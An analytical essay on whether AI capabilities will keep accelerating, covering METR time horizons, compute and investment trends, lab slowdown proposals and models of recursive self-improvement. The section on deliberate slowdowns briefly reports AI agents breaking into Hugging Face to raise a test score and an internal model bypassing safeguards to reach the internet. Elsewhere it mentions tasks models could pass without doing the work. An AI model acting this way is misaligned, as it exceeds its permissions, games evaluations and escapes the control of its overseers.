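AI systems still have room to improve on other tests. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, and 51.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, on which AI systems struggled to learn from their earlier attempts.

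### How often a model has to succeed

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objects that METR's best-known figures use a success threshold of only 50%, which few employers would accept in work such as accounting.

Time horizons are much shorter when a higher success rate is required. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success (its value before the March correction) and one hour at 80%. METR says both horizons have grown at similar rates. If that continues, the 80% horizon will grow at the same pace as the 50% horizon but lag it by about 15 months, since a 14-fold gap is 3.8 doublings at four months each. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed Opus 4.6 by about two months, already had an 80% horizon of roughly three hours.

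The reply is weaker for work where one mistake in a hundred is too many. Opus 4.6's two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.53, which would put its 99% horizon at eight seconds. That estimate is unreliable because it extends the curve far beyond the data that determine its shape. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects the 99% trend to resemble the trends at lower success rates but hasn't measured it.

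How useful a 50% success rate is depends partly on whether retrying helps. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could recognise a correct answer without effort and let the model keep trying would raise its success rate from about half to about two-thirds. A person would still have to do the remaining tasks, and might not know in advance which ones they were.

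### Tasks that are easy to check

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program to mark the answers, while most jobs have neither. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. It has found that models do worse when tasks are messier and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. Models could do research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for impossible requests and faulty tools. Converting the models' ECI scores into METR horizons gives figures 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

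Part of that gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's contractors are new to each project, and an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. The same piece of work would therefore count as a much shorter task at OpenAI than at METR. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold, which is less than a year of progress at the benchmark's pace.

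Naam finds that the gap is growing, which makes it harder to dismiss. OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, and its July results were about the same as the average for January to July. This is the best evidence against taking METR's doubling time at face value. But it covers less than a year at a single company, and researchers may give the models harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

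In November, other tests of real work also found that models fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results concern how well models do such work, but the first premise depends on how fast they are improving at it, which will take repeated tests to measure.

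### Faulty and leaked questions

Errors in a test can make models look worse than they are, because a correct solution fails if the answer key is wrong. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so the scores of 5% from July 2025 and 97.6% from September 2026 come from different versions of the test. Mistakes on that scale might explain part of the rise, but not most of it. METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53 in its January edition, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could get credit without doing the work.

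Leaks have the opposite effect, because a model can score well from memory if test questions and answers end up in its training data. METR keeps many of its tasks private for this reason, and its staff review suspicious runs for cheating. Unsolved problems are better protection, since there is no answer to leak. OpenAI says its models have helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and in September it reported a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Results like these make it hard to attribute the rise in mathematical ability to memorised answers, but they don't show whether memorisation inflated scores on older public tests of other skills.

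### Would a steady pace be enough?

The economist Noah Smith, writing on his blog Noahpinion in November 2026, argues that the dispute over an intelligence explosion matters less than people think. He says that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and that nobody counts this as an explosion. If AI keeps improving at its present steady rate, he expects it to surpass people in most fields within "a fairly small number of years". Todd likewise thinks that if the trends simply continue, they will probably bring something like AGI in three or four years.

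The arithmetic supports them if the trends hold. The table shows when the time horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, for two starting points and three constant doubling times.

| Starting point in autumn 2026 | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | mid-2028 | end of 2029 | 2032 |
| 16 minutes (work at OpenAI, 80% success) | early 2031 | 2034 | 2039 |

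Even the least favourable combination of starting horizon and doubling time reaches that point before 2040 without any acceleration. Starting from minutes instead of days delays this by less than three years if the horizon doubles every four months, because repeated doubling quickly turns minutes into days. The doubling time is a weaker assumption than the starting horizon. Nobody has shown that the horizon for real work doubles every four months, or even every twelve, and OpenAI's figures for the first seven months of 2026 show little growth. Sustaining a constant rate also requires large increases in computing power and spending, which may not continue.

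Smith's argument about how AI's capabilities will affect the economy is less certain. He expects AI to cross a threshold of usefulness in one activity after another, setting off a quick burst of productivity each time, and cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines as precedents. But American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year while both technologies spread. To raise that rate, AI would have to set off many more of these bursts at once than those technologies did.

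## Whether computing power, algorithms and money can sustain the pace

AI progress over the past few years has required enormous growth in computing power, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Frontier training runs use about five times as much compute each year, and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of it. Some of the technology companies paying for the data centres now spend more than their businesses bring in. These inputs can't all keep growing as they have, and the two leading laboratories have also begun to slow down deliberately.

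### Chips, power and training time

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, or fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year. Multiplied together, these increases roughly account for the growth in computing power. The table adds Epoch's estimates for chips and data centres, some from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

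| Input | Growth a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier model | 5× | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4× | 2023–2025 |
| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres | about 3× | 2023–2025 |
| World stock of AI chips, by computing power | about 3× | 2025 |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | since 2023 |

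Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips, partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown by about 1.4 times a year and will reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer usually does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

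The leading laboratories have also taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

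Data centres also take time to build. A gigawatt-scale one, which uses as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site by then, the computing power of the largest data centre will have grown a little over twofold a year, far more slowly than training compute has. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but each site still needs electricity and chips. Three manufacturers make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need, so a memory shortage could delay chips that buyers have already ordered.

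### Who pays for it

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own much of the hardware. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

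LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America forecasts spending of up to $1,163 billion in 2027. If that figure covers the same four companies, their spending would rise by about 60%. Since a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, they could buy about 2.4 times as much as in 2026, which is close to the present growth in chip sales. Even the top of the forecast therefore supports steady growth in the supply of chips, but not fivefold growth in training compute, unless the laboratories take a bigger share.

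The big technology companies can no longer pay for all their AI investment from their own earnings, so they have turned to lenders and shareholders for the rest. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of cash left after investment in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Shareholders are uneasy. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day after its October results, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*.

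The main reason to expect funding to continue is that customers are paying for AI. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* takes these figures from the company's share prospectus, and they are best treated as unaudited. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in that half-year, and the company's operating loss was only $0.7 billion. Its headline loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from a non-cash accounting charge.

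Other companies' revenue has grown quickly too. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. The price of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. This suggests that the industry had enough customers in early 2026 but too few chips.

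But costs are growing too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, about 25 times its annualized revenue in early 2026. The commitments presumably fall due over many years, but the company can meet them only if revenue keeps growing fast. Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

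Revenue could plausibly finance the present pace for another year or two. Once the leading laboratories had most of the world's chips, however, quadrupling their compute every year would require total spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year (4 / 1.5). Epoch AI suggests that AI investment might be about $1 trillion in 2027. It would then have to reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the whole world produces today. Epoch concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically. Rising compute can therefore support the first premise, that capabilities keep rising fast, for only a few years unless the third premise also proves true.

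### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms could make up for some of the missing compute, but nobody knows exactly how fast they are improving. Researchers usually measure how much less compute a newer method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates of this kind are around threefold a year.

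Estimates of tenfold or more usually depend on a broader measure of performance. Training a model to reason step by step, for example, can make it much better at solving problems without making it much better at predicting text. If researchers instead measure the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a mathematics or programming test, gains from reasoning and better data count as efficiency. Estimates are also higher when they cover a short period that includes a breakthrough. A small model that learns from a large model's answers can seem extremely efficient if the calculation leaves out the compute used for the large one. A broad measure reflects capability better, but it is easier to inflate. Cunningham and colleagues list efficiency growth inside the laboratories among the biggest unknowns.

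Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the gains from algorithmic progress also depend on scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has a bigger advantage over its predecessor when both have more compute, so small models have gained much less than the largest ones.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a training run of *C* units of compute with a new method matches a run of *C*^1.2 units with the old one. The new method then needs less compute by a factor of *C*^0.2, which is about 16 when *C* is a million and 63 when *C* is a billion. A laboratory that moved from the smaller scale to the larger would roughly quadruple its efficiency gain without inventing anything else. If compute stopped growing, that part of the improvement would stop too. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, so a shortage could slow the development of new methods.

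### What a slowdown in compute would leave

If the compute used in a frontier training run grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If spending on training then leveled off, better chips would still raise compute about 1.5-fold a year. With the same gains in algorithmic efficiency, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year.

| Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | Effective compute growth a year | Time to grow tenfold | ECI points a year |
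|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 11 months | 14 |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 18 months | 8.5 |
| 1.5× | 2× | 3× | 25 months | 6 |

The last column assumes that the first row describes the present, when the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, and that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. Progress in the second row would then be 60% as fast as it is now. By Epoch's rule of thumb for converting ECI points, METR's time horizon would double about every seven months instead of every four. Starting from 40 hours, it would reach a working year about a year and a half later than at the present pace.

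The third row allows for efficiency gains that depend on scale. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year regardless of scale, the loss of compute matters less, and progress continues at 73% of its present speed.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, predicted in February 2026 that there would be "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His comments in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* focus on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Developers at first used little compute for this stage, so they could increase the amount very quickly. Ord reckoned that they could raise it about tenfold before it matched the compute used for pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, and perhaps another tenfold after that. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as that budget does. Ord also thinks reinforcement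 learning helps mainly with tasks whose answers are easy to check.

Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Since a million is about 2^20, error falls roughly as *C*^−0.05, and ten times the compute removes only about 11% of it. Reducing error is therefore expensive, but this formula doesn't measure how useful each reduction is. The ECI has risen steadily while compute grew exponentially, and GPT-6 Astra's score in September showed no slowdown. However, Ord's main prediction is for 2027 and later, so it hasn't been tested yet.

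Another essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that scaling that would have taken six years would take 20 or 25. Training compute now grows fivefold a year, so the slower rate would be about 1.5- to 1.7-fold, close to the example above. The essay adds that developers will run out of natural text at about the same time, and that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against this last suggestion, at least where answers are easy to check.

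*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years if investment only grew as fast as the economy, because algorithmic efficiency triples each year and hardware improves 1.4-fold. That is a good reason not to expect progress to stop, but it is weaker evidence about speed, because it assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without the growth in compute. Growth in training compute will probably slow before 2030, and capabilities would then improve more slowly, but still quickly by the standards of most technologies.

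### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also choose to go more slowly than their resources allow. OpenAI paused training in July 2026 after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September it again delayed training its most powerful models, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, still appeared by late November.

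In July some OpenAI researchers also signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for government support for an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the phrase means influencing when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called on companies to slow the improvement of their models, but added that "Progress will still seem fast".

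Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic went a little further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company has delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

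The six-week delay is small compared with the trend. At 14 ECI points a year, it sets progress back by about 1.6 points, slightly less than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research, so the actual loss is probably smaller. But Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its security work hasn't progressed enough by January.

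Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation that could have a larger effect. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Early in 2026 Anthropic's major releases were two to three months apart, so the wait could last about as long as the gap between models. Amodei would also let regulators block the training or use of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had kept up. He prefers this to a cap on compute, but hasn't proposed specific levels.

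OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before moving to the next level. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's intelligence by how well it predicts text, though its chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate this differently, as UA.News reports. OpenAI has not said what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

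President Donald Trump was sceptical of the September call to slow down, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagrees with it. Nvidia sells the chips, so it would lose orders if companies trained fewer models. But slowing down could suit the laboratories, because each new model costs more than the last. Some critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the delay, and Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced it.

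The White House has supported part of the programme. Amodei says its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to his proposal for independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and the United States has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits how fast companies improve their models. Lotz reports that pressure for new restrictions is growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Without a law, companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could be accused of running a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

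## When AI that does AI research would keep accelerating by itself

If growth in computing power slows before 2030, AI capabilities can keep rising at their present pace only if algorithms improve faster. Recursive self-improvement might speed up algorithms' improvement. In the strongest version of the second premise, it leads to an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in AI capability.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

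In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, he argued, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good's conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, and each later gain is half the previous one. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good's argument also needs the premise that research doesn't get harder faster than researchers get better. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection and add that a shortage of some other input could also stop the loop.

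A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy compares machine design with chess, where returns diminish. If a machine's intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The author finds such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design, but admits that nobody can know for sure.

### The Jones research equation

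Economists usually describe how research gets harder with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. For AI it becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *L^λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers contribute. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly research gets harder. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *L^λ* / *A^β*. When *β* is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

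Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that ideas get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. AI developers have used up some easy gains too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Developers can make each of those improvements only once.

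The number of AI researchers can grow faster than the number of human ones. If efficiency doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, so the same chips can run twice as many. With the stock of chips fixed, *L* therefore grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so progress accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Progress can speed up even as research gets harder, provided that the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

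The table works through three cases with *β* = 1, assuming that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | *λ* = 0.8 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 15% longer | the same | 13% shorter |
| Tenth doubling | 21 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| First ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 10 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |
| Infinitely many doublings | never | never | 3.9 years |

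At *λ* = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take a finite time, 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + ..., or about 7.7 times the length of the first. At *λ* = 0.8, each doubling divides the growth rate by about 1.15, so the next takes about 1.15 times as long.

A *λ* above 1 means that researchers make one another more productive, which Tadepalli's model rules out. But acceleration requires only that the ratio *λ*/*β* exceed 1, so *λ* itself can be lower. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, the ratio is again 1.2 and progress still accelerates, though each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last.

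### Estimating the returns to software research

The ratio *λ*/*β*, often written *r*, is the return to research, or the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

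If an AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double efficiency, then after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the one before. The two researchers then finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and efficiency reaches infinity eight months after the start. Research gets harder in both examples, but progress speeds up only in the second, because each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

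Before AI takes over the research, economists can estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. Eth and Davidson report that the median family of computer algorithms became 28% more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. Epoch AI estimates an *r* of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for chess programs.

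Eth and Davidson first estimate a range of 1 to 4 for AI software. They go above most of Epoch's figures because those leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, and an explosion driven by software alone would lack that growth. Each adjustment is a judgement that could change the estimate by a factor of about two, and the threshold is in the middle of the final range.

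Their figure for computing hardware is about 7, though they think it may be too high. Bloom and colleagues found ideas getting harder to find in semiconductors, among other industries. Returns in chip design were still far above one, so Bloom's result does not prove that an explosion is impossible.

Progress could still be fast below the threshold. Eth and Davidson expect AI to contribute far more research labour than people do soon after it can do all AI research. They guess that the doubling time for efficiency would drop from about six months to one or two months. If it dropped to one month and *r* were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but AI software would still improve about 30-fold in the first ten months. If *r* were 3, the first doubling would also take a month, and the next ones would take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and so on, until the software reached physical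 limits.

### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop is with current models. They multiply three elasticities: how much efficiency rises with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with efficiency. Progress would keep accelerating by itself only if the product is above one.

The first elasticity is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The third comes from the historical relation between compute and ECI scores, where roughly 15% more effective compute adds one point. Gaining one point through better algorithms therefore takes about 15% more efficiency, and keeping up the same rate of progress afterwards takes about 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself if the better model supplies that effort. For example,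 Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual gain from a longer period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is too little for AI research to keep accelerating by itself.

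Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it is the staff's own estimate. It also measures people's work, which is only one input to research. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest point may have added more than the earlier ones. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the top of the published estimates, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and 9% is enough.

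Naam concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He bases this partly on OpenAI's figures. By his account, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

His estimate fits Cunningham and colleagues' formula if AI has helped much less than Anthropic's staff believe. If research productivity had risen 1.6-fold over those 16 ECI points, the loop would be about five times too weak to keep accelerating by itself, and if it had risen 1.3-fold, about ten times too weak. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would make the loop between 3.5 and 7 times too weak.

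### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, as the Jones equation does, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. AI can improve by doing a larger share of the tasks, which he calls capability, or by doing more work per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency.

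An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit overall progress. The same chips have to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

He combines four published estimates and finds that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. The staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the ratio of the two numbers' logarithms gives a return on efficiency of 1.07. He measures capability by METR's time horizon. He estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. Counting only horizon growth from better software, he calculates a return on capability of 3.45.

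Both returns exceed one, but the inputs are so uncertain that Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the result. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

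Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose and on a model that leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. One of his four efficiency estimates is very different from the other three. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on training larger models. If only that part would continue when the stock of chips is fixed, the return on efficiency would be about 0.1, far below the threshold.

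The capability estimate is less certain than it seems. Tadepalli's figure for the spread of long tasks depends on tasks that take a person more than four hours, and only 15 of those have measured times. The estimate also assumes that METR's well-specified tasks resemble AI research. If the horizon for real research doubles more slowly than about every 15 months, and the other inputs stay the same, capability fails the test too. OpenAI's internal figures for the first seven months of 2026 don't rule this out.

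### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | Estimate | AI's part in the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | *r* above 1 | 0.5–2 with fixed hardware | AI does all of it |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 15% more research productivity per ECI point | 9% or less | what AI contributes now |
| Tadepalli | both returns above 1 | 1.07 and 3.45 | AI takes over more tasks each year |
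| Naam | a loop 5–10 times stronger | – | what AI contributes now |

Much of the disagreement comes from how much of the research AI is doing in each case (last column). Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI could do all AI research, while Naam and Cunningham et al. measure the contribution of AI that mostly assists people. The feedback loop could therefore be too weak to sustain acceleration now but become strong enough as AI takes over more of the research.

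Cunningham and colleagues offer a second way to calculate the effect of better AI on research, and so how much the loop might strengthen. Based on estimates from 2023, one more ECI point has about the same effect as running 15–30% more copies of the AI. They multiply that figure by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers to get the effect on research as a whole. If the share were 100%, each point would add 15–30%, which meets the threshold. If it were below about one half, even the higher figure would not meet it. Laboratories don't publish the share, although OpenAI has said that internal coding took up 100 times as much of its research compute in July 2026 as six months earlier.

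The estimates also differ in what they count as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff. If he also counted the computing power used for experiments, research effort would have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the return on efficiency would fall from 1.07, which implies acceleration, to 0.8, which implies slowdown.

The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic can't settle the matter, because the company's computing power was still growing.

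### Computing power for experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. If AI made researchers plentiful while the number of chips stayed fixed, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Suppose that compute makes up two-thirds of research spending and labour one-third, and that research output is *E*^(2/3) × *L*^(1/3), where *E* is the computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding computing power then raises output by only 26%. With a return to research of 0.8, the loop would have about a quarter of the strength it needs to keep accelerating by itself.

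Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run an experiment of that size. In the calculation above, *E* would then grow along with *A*, and the loop's strength would return to its full value of 0.8. They also expect AI researchers to choose experiments better, catch errors before running them and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones.

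This reply is weaker if the best ideas work only at large scale, as Gundlach's results suggest. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories may have found methods that work only at large scale because they were expanding their compute and looking for ways to use it. With a fixed stock of chips, laboratories would have a reason to look for other methods.

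Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether research labour can replace compute. They found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which would let AI labour make up for a shortage of chips. It was about zero when they instead counted how many experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models, which would make extra researchers useless without more chips. Which result applies depends on how large the experiments have to be.

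### The time each round takes

A better AI researcher can't help until it has been built, and training a frontier model can take months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord, uses "generation time" for the time each round of AI improvement takes. Ord shows that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, a possibility that recent economic models tend to overlook.

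Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI self-improvement, like the one used for epidemics. It equals *χa*/*σ*, where *a* is the boost that a small gain in AI capability could give to later research, *χ* is the fraction of the boost that survives testing and reaches the next model, and *σ* measures how much harder research has become. The effect of the gain grows with each round of improvement if the number is above one and dies away if it is below one.

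The length of a round doesn't affect whether the reproduction number exceeds one, but it limits how fast extra progress can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2, extra progress takes at least about 11 months to double if there is a new model every three months, and at least about 23 months if there is one every six. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore slow such an explosion but not prevent it.

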